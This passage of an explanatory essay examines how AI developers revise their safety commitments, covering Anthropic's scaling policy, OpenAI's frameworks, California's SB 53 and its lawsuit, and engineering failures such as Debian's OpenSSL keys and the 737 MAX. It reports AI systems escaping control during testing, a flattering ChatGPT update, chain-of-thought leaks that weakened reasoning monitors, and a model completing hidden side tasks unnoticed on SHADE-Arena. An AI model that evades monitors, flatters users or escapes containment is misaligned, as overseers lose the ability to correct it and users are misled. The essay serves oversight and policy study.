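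This change is a relaxation in the sense used for the logging rule, because it permits training and release that the old text forbade or allowed only through the footnote. Its timing was better than in most of the earlier examples. NASA signed its waiver for the Shuttle's joints after finding that they broke the fail-safe rule, whereas Anthropic changed its policy before reaching the levels that would have required the stronger safeguards. Even so, the company already expected to fall short of them, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that the highest standard of security for models is "currently not possible". It could have defined the undefined levels to be easy to satisfy, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

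The board had to approve version 3.0 under the same procedure that applies today. Anthropic's announcement explains the company's reasons at length but does not report what the trustees advised, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the consultation changed anything. The company's list of policy versions links to a redline, a copy with every change marked, for each of the next three updates but not for version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite.

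### Karnofsky's reasons and an outside assessment

Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic in 2025, led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, he had argued for if-then commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* summarises his later view: specific commitments were a mistake, and aspirational goals work better. Karnofsky calls the move away from implied promises to pause the biggest change in the new version. He stresses how much effort even the ASL-3 safeguards took, and doubts that governments will regulate enough to bind every developer.

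Williams and Freund also report the argument that weakening the commitment makes honesty easier. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work, so the company had a reason to find that the model had not quite crossed it. With less at stake, it can describe the danger more frankly. NASA managers had a similar incentive, since recording foam loss as an anomaly would have obliged them to resolve it before the next launch. But any rule that costs money to obey gives people a reason to misreport, so the argument, carried far enough, would count against every safety rule with consequences. An independent assessor could reduce the temptation without removing the consequences.

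Williams and Freund published their assessment with GovAI, a research organisation, though the views are their own. Their opinion was rather negative at first but became more positive. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and actually paused, kept it and used the footnote later, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option because they had never thought a pause likely and think a company should be honest about its constraints. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

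Their most useful observation is that Anthropic's starting point has changed. Under the old policy it began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. The two policies might lead to the same safeguards in a given situation, but the burden of proof has shifted. Someone who wanted to release a model without the stronger safeguards used to have to show that a rival was behaving badly, whereas now someone who wants to delay the model has to show that rivals are behaving well or are far behind. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in, and in those cases the new policy permits it to carry on without the stronger safeguards.

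The Risk Reports and the Roadmap compensate for the lost promise by giving outsiders a good deal more information than before, particularly about models that Anthropic uses only internally. But information reduces the danger only if someone acts on it, and Williams and Freund expect a report admitting unacceptable risk to cause less alarm than a pause would have. Anthropic also sets the goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to leave out. An outside review is required only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. Williams and Freund suggest commitments that Anthropic could have made on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or a board vote before releasing models above a certain capability.

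### When a lone pause makes things worse

Anthropic argues mainly that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops while the others continue, the least careful ones will determine the pace of development. The careful company will also lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence everyone else.

A simple calculation shows what this argument needs. Let a be the risk of catastrophe that a company adds by continuing, b the risk from everyone else if it continues, and b′ the risk from everyone else if it pauses. When these risks are small, they roughly add up, so a pause makes the world less safe only if

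b′ > a + b.

Suppose the company adds a risk of 1% and the others add 4%. A pause removes the 1%, so it raises the total risk only if it increases the others' risk by more than a quarter, from 4% to above 5%. This could happen if customers and researchers moved to a reckless competitor. It is much less plausible if the pausing company is one of several similar ones and the rest carry on as before.

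A pause could also make b′ smaller than b. Williams and Freund think stopping would have been a credible signal of serious danger and could have prompted governments or other companies to act. Nobody can measure b′ in advance, and the company estimating it loses money if it concludes that pausing is better. That is the usual reason to want someone else to decide. It explains why Anthropic requires the trust's approval when a decision to proceed rests largely on comparisons with rivals, and it makes the trust's weaker role in amendments harder to justify.

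### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI wrote a similar argument into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. If another developer releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards that it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

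- it judges that the reduction does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

These conditions are better than those in many waivers. OpenAI can't use the clause secretly, and it can't lower its safeguards all the way to its competitor's level, though it can come close. If safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a careless rival at 3, the last condition would let OpenAI drop to 4. Other companies with the same clause could do likewise, and the least careful developer would then determine how far everyone could drop. The first condition should prevent this if OpenAI applies it strictly, but it becomes easier to satisfy as the rival becomes more dangerous, because one more poorly guarded model adds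 less to a risk that is already high. The clause also has no expiry date, so the lower requirements could outlast the rival's model.

Google DeepMind expressed the same idea more loosely in February 2025, when it wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. All three companies have made some commitments conditional on what their rivals do. This is reasonable for each company alone, but it leaves all three waiting for one another.

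OpenAI may change its clause. Axios reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that the company would revise its framework. At the end of September OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. The need for a rewrite supports letting laboratories revise their commitments, because the 2025 framework focused on what a model could do after release, and the Hugging Face attack came from models still being tested. A company that couldn't amend its framework quickly would have kept applying rules written for a different danger.

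### Slowing down without a promise to

Revisable commitments can become stricter as well as looser. Anthropic amended its policy four times between April and July 2026. One update let the trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Another required the company to disclose when it had removed material from the public version, but also let it limit the complete report to as few as 200 employees, when previously all staff with regular clearance could read it.

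Anthropic has also gone beyond what its policy requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing AI development but called halting it "both infeasible and undesirable". The company had paused the general release of new frontier models and put off the first stage of training its next one by at least six weeks, to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic moved technical staff to safety and security work in the meantime. Amodei said that the delay was not prompted by any incident and that it had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

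Supporters of version 3.0 can fairly cite this as evidence that a company can slow down without a binding promise. It also weakens the argument about pausing alone, at least for short pauses. Anthropic accepted what Amodei called "costly delays" less than two weeks after its shares began trading, without waiting for its competitors to do the same.

The company also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop later ones. In the same essay, Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days and says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time. He hopes to formalise these measures eventually. Until then, the company's leaders can shorten the wait as easily as lengthen it, and version 3.4 would not require them to ask the board.

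## The case for making published safety commitments binding

Anthropic's leaders are most likely to shorten the wait when it has become inconvenient, which is also when it would matter most. Critics of letting companies revise their own commitments think the same is true of most of what AI developers have promised. A company can easily keep a safety commitment while its models are weak or its rivals are far behind. Once keeping it means a late release or lost customers, the company can rewrite it, so the critics say it never constrained anything. They want someone outside the company to be able to hold it to the original text, or at least want the company to face serious consequences for breaking the commitment.

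### Time inconsistency

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The best plan to announce today may not be the best plan to carry out later, even if nothing unexpected happens in between. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed the problem in government economic policy in 1977, but it applies to anyone who benefits from being believed.

Suppose an AI developer promises to pause training if a model fails a certain safety test. If people believe the promise, good researchers are readier to join and lawmakers are less inclined to regulate. Say this is worth 10 to the company. The company expects a 20% chance of failing the test, and a pause would cost it 30. Making the promise and keeping it is therefore worth, on average,

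10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4,

which is better than promising nothing. Then the model fails the test. The company already has the 10, and a pause would only cost it 30. If revising the promise costs less than 30 in lost trust, the company will revise it. But people who see this coming won't believe the promise in the first place, and the company never gets the 10. It would have done better if it had been unable to revise.

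The example also shows that the critics overstate their case a little. Suppose the company's loss from a pause is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60, and revising the promise would lose it 15 in trust. The company will then keep its promise a quarter of the time, when the loss from a pause is below 15. Anthropic's decision to activate its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 might be a case like this, since it took a lot of work but didn't stop the company from releasing models. A revisable promise fails when the loss from a pause is larger, and those are the cases people most wanted it for.

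Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the company's scaling policy "binds them to a mast", as Mowshowitz reports. The phrase refers to the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can't steer towards the Sirens, and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. The comparison was too generous, because Anthropic's own board could release the company from the policy.

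### Who relied on Anthropic's promises

Mowshowitz's critique of version 3.0, which dropped Anthropic's general commitment to pause, is largely about reliance. He acknowledges that Anthropic had technically reserved the right to change its policy, but argues that it benefited from a widespread belief that it wouldn't abandon the central promise and did too little to correct that belief.

In response to Anthropic's original policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote frameworks of their own, and California and New York later put the idea into law. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues that Anthropic also used its commitments to make the case for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. If he is right, the public may have ended up with a rule that companies can revise instead of a binding one. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee,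 replies that the company meant to make regulation more likely by showing that such commitments could work.

Thomas concedes that the policy played some role in recruiting people who worried about safety, and that many staff, including himself, made the commitments sound more ironclad than they turned out to be. He thinks this showed "pretty poor judgement". Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, had told one critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the critic plainly hadn't read the policy. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that they would never change. Thomas's admissions carry more weight because much of the evidence about private conversations comes from Habryka, who already distrusted the company.

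Neither Mowshowitz nor Habryka thinks Anthropic should have paused simply because it had said it would. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and supports dropping it, but still wants the company held accountable for breaking its word. These two positions are compatible. Courts usually treat contracts in a similar way, by making someone who breaks a contract pay damages without forcing them to carry it out. People can then break a promise that would be very wasteful to keep, but they still face a penalty. However, nobody had a contract with Anthropic that required a pause, so the only penalty is to its reputation. Mowshowitz suggests that the company should at least say it is "intending" to do things instead of "committed" to them.

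In April 2026 he predicted that Anthropic would use its rivals' behaviour as an excuse to go ahead almost regardless of the risk, and said he would admit he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next training run by at least six weeks is some evidence against his prediction, although six weeks may not count as extended. The delay does less to answer the argument about reliance, because Anthropic had not promised it and so nobody could have planned around it.

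### Promises made in error

Karnofsky defends version 3.0 by arguing that companies don't yet know enough to choose binding commitments wisely. A mistaken commitment can do harm, as Anthropic's three-month testing rule did, and a pause by one company alone might do more harm. Thomas adds that trying rules voluntarily lets everyone find the bad ones before a legislature makes them compulsory.

However, a rule can be binding without being permanent if its author needs someone else's agreement to loosen it. An outsider who heard why Anthropic wanted six months between tests would probably have agreed. The company could still tighten its rules without asking anyone. Getting outside approval would take time, and it requires outsiders who understand the technology, who are hard to find when most of the experts work for the developers.

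Mowshowitz argues that if a company's commitment depends on what rivals do, the company should say so when it makes the commitment. The old policy did mention rivals, but only as an exception for emergencies. A promise to pause if two named competitors also pause would be weaker than an unconditional one, but the competitors would know what they could gain by agreeing. The company would also be more likely to keep the promise under pressure, because it would have less reason to rewrite it.

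Karnofsky treats the angry reaction to version 3.0 as another reason to avoid hard commitments. Mowshowitz replies that the anger was the enforcement mechanism. In the earlier example, anger accounts for most of the 15 that the company loses by revising its promise. If a company announces that its goals are only aspirations, people will be less angry the next time it misses one, so the company will lose less by missing it.

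Karnofsky's argument works well for technical details such as the interval between tests. It is less persuasive for the promise to pause, because Anthropic could easily have foreseen in 2023 that some competitors might not follow its example.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them. Fortune (2026) reports that it also bars misleading statements about compliance. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. These developers are therefore legally bound by a promise in their framework for as long as it stays there.

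The developer must review its framework at least once a year and may change it at any time. If it makes a material modification, meaning a significant change to what the framework requires, it has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification, which nobody has to find convincing. Under this wording, a company could apparently loosen a rule on 1 March, release a model under the looser rule on 5 March, and publish the new text and justification on 31 March.

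The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess their frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework has become inadequate or that they are not following it. They must keep a changelog recording how and why they made each update, and give the updated framework to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming it. This deadline is shorter than California's deadline for telling the public. The European public may learn less than California's, because the Code calls for publishing only a summary, and only where this helps to manage the risk.

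New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law and includes a similar duty to publish and justify material changes.

These laws demand disclosure of a weakening, but they do not make a developer get permission for it. In terms of the two sets used for the logging rule, SB 53 penalises a company whose behaviour falls outside S, but lets the same company enlarge S and explain later. This gives developers a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has criticised OpenAI's corporate restructuring, argues that this has already happened. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, written to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code, alongside its existing Preparedness Framework. According to the coalition, the company risks penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the new document, but the new document is weaker in several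 ways:

- it omits the commitment to stop further development when a model reaches critical capabilities;
- it says OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders, where the older framework provides for working with them on tests;
- it applies largely to models released outside the company, where the older framework also covers internal use.

OpenAI has not withdrawn the stronger document. But if the coalition is right about the penalties, a company can keep its ambitious promises on its website and put those that carry legal risk in a more cautious document.

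Ambiguous wording is another difficulty. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said the group had misinterpreted the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous", according to Fortune. If ambiguity turns out to be a good defence, writing vaguely will make developers safer from penalties.

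### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give investigators detailed information. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

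No court has ruled on these allegations, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He told the Associated Press that the company had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI's assurances could still have been misleading even if every laboratory has the same problem, but the point may help the company argue that its testing was no more reckless than anyone else's. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition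 Law* (2026), prepared with three other groups the same month, names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI.

The state brings its first claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A company can violate this law by misleading people about its safeguards, even if it had no duty to promise them. However, the deception part of the claim depends on a gap between what OpenAI said and what it did. It would have been weaker if OpenAI had announced in June that it would monitor its test agents less closely.

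The second claim is public nuisance, which concerns harm to a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. A company can't avoid this claim by rewriting its policy, because the harm would be the same whatever the policy said. Nuisance law could therefore restrain a relaxation in a way that SB 53 doesn't, but developers would find it hard to predict what a court would consider a nuisance.

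Besides court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the state wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which would not deter a company of OpenAI's size. Courts can also count violations by the number of people misled, which could produce a far larger sum.

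### Outside assessors at OpenAI

A lawsuit usually comes after the harm. Assessors working inside a company could notice earlier when it departs from its commitments, including in the engineering rules that outsiders don't normally see. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

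OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, the day California sued. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the assessors would get some of the same resources its researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from different stages of training. They can also talk to the researchers and engineers responsible for the work. Mowshowitz sets out the terms in a later post.

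| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
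| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended | Six weeks, with no public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyse the internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's publication terms are fairly strong, though readers may learn that evidence is missing without learning what it was. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

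Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Most importantly, none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and promises. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and that none of the colleagues he asked had a good answer for why this was necessary after Altman's public pledge.

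OpenAI calls this a first phase and connects it to the nonbinding accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. If the pilot leads to broader access, OpenAI may just be late in fulfilling the pledge. Otherwise, it will have weakened a commitment about two months after making it, without formally revising it.

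### Can an outsider block a relaxation?

No outsider has a general power to stop a leading American AI developer from loosening its framework. The disclosure laws don't grant that power, and the announced terms of OpenAI's assessments don't let any assessor stop a training run or veto a policy change.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. This could undo some of a relaxation's effects in Europe, but the Commission would be acting against a dangerous model, and the developer would not have needed its consent to change the framework.

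OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but it belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. This authority was one of 20 concessions that California and Delaware secured when they allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that it twice formally requested delays to models and met no resistance. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not published the contract defining the committee's authority over safety and security, so outsiders can't tell whether that authority covers changes to the framework. In September 2026, Kolter was also the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not sit on the company's board. Still, these concessions have a firmer basis than a policy OpenAI can replace, because OpenAI made them to two state governments.

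California's lawsuit could produce a stronger constraint. If the state wins and a judge orders OpenAI to maintain particular safeguards, the company would have to return to court before loosening them. In writing the order, the judge would face Karnofsky's problem of setting rules for a technology that changes quickly. An order that specified today's monitoring methods could oblige OpenAI to keep using them after better ones existed, until the court agreed to a change.

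## Whether a relaxation can be recognised when it is made

A rule that requires approval to loosen a safeguard, such as a court order that makes a company ask the judge first, works only if someone notices that a change loosens the safeguard. NASA's managers knew they were granting a waiver when they let the Shuttle fly with a joint that broke the fail-safe rule. But in many later failures, people weakened a guarantee while silencing a warning, improving an aircraft's handling or adding a training signal, and hardly anyone thought of the change as loosening a rule.

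### Debian's guessable keys

Debian is a volunteer-maintained version of the Linux operating system. It includes OpenSSL, a library that other programs use for encryption. OpenSSL makes keys from random numbers, so a key is only as hard to guess as the numbers used to make it. According to *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008), OpenSSL's random number generator keeps a pool of data from unpredictable sources, such as the operating system's random device, and scrambles the pool to produce its output. It also keeps a running estimate of how much unpredictability the pool contains, and returns an error if the estimate is too low.

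The generator also mixed in the contents of memory that the program had not yet filled. OpenSSL's developers did this on purpose, since the leftover data might add a little unpredictability and could not reduce it. But reading unfilled memory is usually a mistake. Valgrind, a tool that looks for such mistakes, gave so many warnings about OpenSSL that programmers struggled to find the real bugs. In April 2006 a Debian user reported the warnings, and Kurt Roeckx, who maintained the package, traced them to two almost identical lines of code.

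One of those lines mattered very little, and OpenSSL already had a setting to switch it off. The other added outside data to the pool. After Roeckx removed both, almost the only thing that still varied between runs was the process ID, the number the operating system gives each running program. That left 32,767 possible seeds, so an affected computer could generate only that many different keys of a given type and size for SSH, the usual tool for logging in to remote computers. An attacker trying one key a second would have found the right one within about nine hours.

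On 1 May 2006, before removing both lines, Roeckx asked about them on an OpenSSL mailing list. He wrote that he had no idea what removing them would really do to the generator, but guessed that the pool might receive less entropy (unpredictability). *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation* (Edge, 2008) recounts that the few people who answered did not object. One of them, Ulf Möller, wrote from an OpenSSL address, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." He may have meant only a temporary change while debugging. Cox read it as approval to change the released version until a reader of his post suggested that Möller might have meant a temporary change.

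Ben Laurie, of OpenSSL's core team, later said that the list was not for discussing OpenSSL's development. However, the project's website described it as being for that purpose and did not include the address Laurie suggested instead.

Roeckx suspected the change had a drawback and asked the experts, who probably answered without looking at the code. He had quoted the lines without naming the functions they came from, and he never sent OpenSSL the finished patch. Cox and Edge both think a review of the patch would probably have exposed the mistake.

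Roeckx's edit looked like a bugfix because it fixed what Valgrind had reported as an error. But it also broke a different guarantee, that nobody can guess the keys. OpenSSL's own safeguard didn't detect this because the edited function still raised the estimate of unpredictability whenever a program passed it data, even though it no longer added the data to the pool. The generator therefore kept running without an error.

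Ordinary tests would have missed it too. Cox points out that the output of any single run still looked random, and that the trouble appeared only when two computers produced the same output. Alpern and Schneider define a property as a set of individual executions, but "different computers rarely make the same key" concerns many executions at once, so no log from one run can prove a violation. Someone would have had to collect keys from many computers and look for duplicates. If process IDs were evenly spread, a little over 200 keys would have given an even chance of finding a duplicate.

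According to a chat log that Sam Hocevar posted under Cox's article, Luciano Bello found the flaw by accident when he needed a lot of prime numbers for a project and noticed that he was getting repeats. Weimer (2008), in *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, announced the discovery on 13 May 2008, almost 20 months after the first faulty version went out. The advisory lists what had relied on the generator, including keys for SSH, private networks, the internet's naming system and secure websites. DSA keys made on a sound computer also had to be replaced if they had been used on an affected Debian system, because DSA needs a fresh secret random number for each signature.

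### The Boeing 737 MAX

A change made during development of the Boeing 737 MAX got past the company's formal process for assessing hazards. The MAX was an update of an older airliner, with larger engines that tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. In the original design, MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when both the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and the g-force were high. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time.

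In March 2016, after flight tests showed handling problems at low speed as well, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised its limit at those speeds to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition. One faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now trigger MCAS in ordinary flight, and it could act again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it. Faulty readings from one sensor triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

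Boeing had classified an unwanted activation as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. The classification determined how much protection the design needed. US certification rules don't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophic outcome, so a "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, found in October 2019 that nobody had adequately reviewed and updated the assumptions about MCAS as its design changed. As at San Onofre, the formal approval relied on an analysis that did not describe the equipment well enough.

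Boeing's choice of name made MCAS harder to recognise as a new function. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing staff had proposed in 2013 describing MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function called Speed Trim, because a new function might mean more certification work and more pilot training. Boeing's label was partly a choice, whereas Roeckx seems to have believed his was accurate.

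Several people knew enough to warn others. The House committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The US Department of Transportation's Inspector General reported in 2020 that test-flight staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew about the 2016 increase, but that key certification engineers and the people who decided on pilot training did not. The technical review found that information about MCAS had reached separate groups in fragments, so few people understood its combined significance. Most airline pilots did not learn that MCAS existed until after the first crash, because Boeing had left a description of it out of their manual.

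### ChatGPT's flattery and Grok's instructions

AI developers can change how a product behaves for all its users without changing any rule. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the difference to be subtle. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days, after users complained.

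OpenAI's published guidelines already said that its models should not flatter people. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had combined several changes that had each looked helpful separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that together these changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Its automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured flattery, and OpenAI released the model based on the test and trial results.

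Unlike Debian's users, these testers had noticed something before the release, but their impression didn't count as a reason to stop. OpenAI said that from then on it would formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and that problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could block a launch even without numerical evidence.

A rule like this will produce false alarms. Suppose one update in 20 is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the sound ones. Then about 30% of the updates that worry them are bad. A company that investigates every worry will mostly find nothing wrong. That is tolerable if each investigation takes a few days, but managers with a release date will remember the false alarms.

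A problem at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was much easier to recognise. In May 2025 someone there edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company's chatbot Grok receives before each conversation. The edit told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. Users noticed within hours. xAI said the edit was unauthorised, broke internal policy and bypassed its code review process.

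Grok's prompt was in a known place, and xAI already had a rule requiring review of edits to it. The company announced that it would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish the prompts. Outsiders can then compare versions, but this helps only if the published text matches what Grok receives.

### When graders saw the reasoning

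Some developers try to keep a model's written reasoning away from graders during training. Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its report on Claude Opus 4.5 that December to clarify that it was still not training on the model's reasoning. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had broken this practice by mistake. During training of Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error in some tasks gave the scoring code access to the reasoning in about 8% of episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

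Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier incidents. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.) In one, a separate error exposed a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's reasoning, under 0.01% of samples, near the end of its training. The other involved the earlier Claude Opus 4 and seems to have happened because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether it wanted to avoid such training, and nobody can recognise a departure from a rule that the company hasn't settled on.

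Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says that Anthropic later found more leaks after believing it had removed almost all the sources. The report gives estimates for several models, which Mowshowitz describes as lower bounds. Redwood Research suggests checking 100 random training episodes by reading exactly what the scoring code received. The last column below gives the chance that such a sample would include at least one exposed episode, which is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ if a share p of all episodes is exposed.

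| Model | Estimated share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 random episodes include one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | Over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |

The check would almost certainly have caught the error in Mythos Preview if the person reading the samples knew they should not contain reasoning. It is much less likely to catch small leaks. Someone would have to read about 3,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of finding a leak that affects one in 1,000.

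Redwood Research also proposes a test that a computer can run on a large scale. Take a finished episode, change the reasoning, leave everything else alone and score it again. If a is what the model did, c its original reasoning, c′ the altered reasoning and r the score, the rule requires

r(a, c) = r(a, c′).

If the two scores differ by more than the grader's normal variation, the reasoning has affected the score. Like the test for Debian's keys, this compares two runs, because what influenced a score can't be inferred from that score alone. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the problem in the 4.6 models would have taken a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty tasks before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. It guesses that many groups were writing training tasks in parallel and that nobody was directly responsible for checking all of them.

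The damage is hard to measure. In April Anthropic did not know whether the exposure had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. But when the model reasoned at length on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time, up from around zero for earlier models. By August, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believed the leaks had substantially reduced how well people can monitor the model through its reasoning. Redwood Research warns that later models could inherit the problem if a developer trains them on earlier models' reasoning. It also notes that Anthropic's safety argument does not depend much on monitoring the reasoning, and that these errors are public because Anthropic reported them.

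### An exemption for 133 million exchanges

The August report also disclosed a mistake that fits the definition of a relaxation more closely. Anthropic runs filters, which it calls classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company introduced models with these safeguards in May 2025, but the filters did not run on some contractors' conversations until April 2026. According to Mowshowitz, the conversations came from vendors who supply human feedback for training and were labelled "internal use". About 50,000 people took part in 133 million exchanges, or roughly 400,000 a day.

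An exemption for internal use may have been sensible for a small group of employees, but the "internal" label came to cover tens of thousands of people outside the company while the safeguard officially remained in force. This is like redefining "action" in the logging rule, except that the definition seems to have widened without anyone deciding that it should. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse, according to Webull, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls the company was building in August to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards.

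Developers sometimes knowingly weaken one safeguard for a good reason. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 began in a cybersecurity test. For such tests, developers often reduce a model's refusals to measure what it can do, which makes safety depend more on containment.

### Coding agents that game the check

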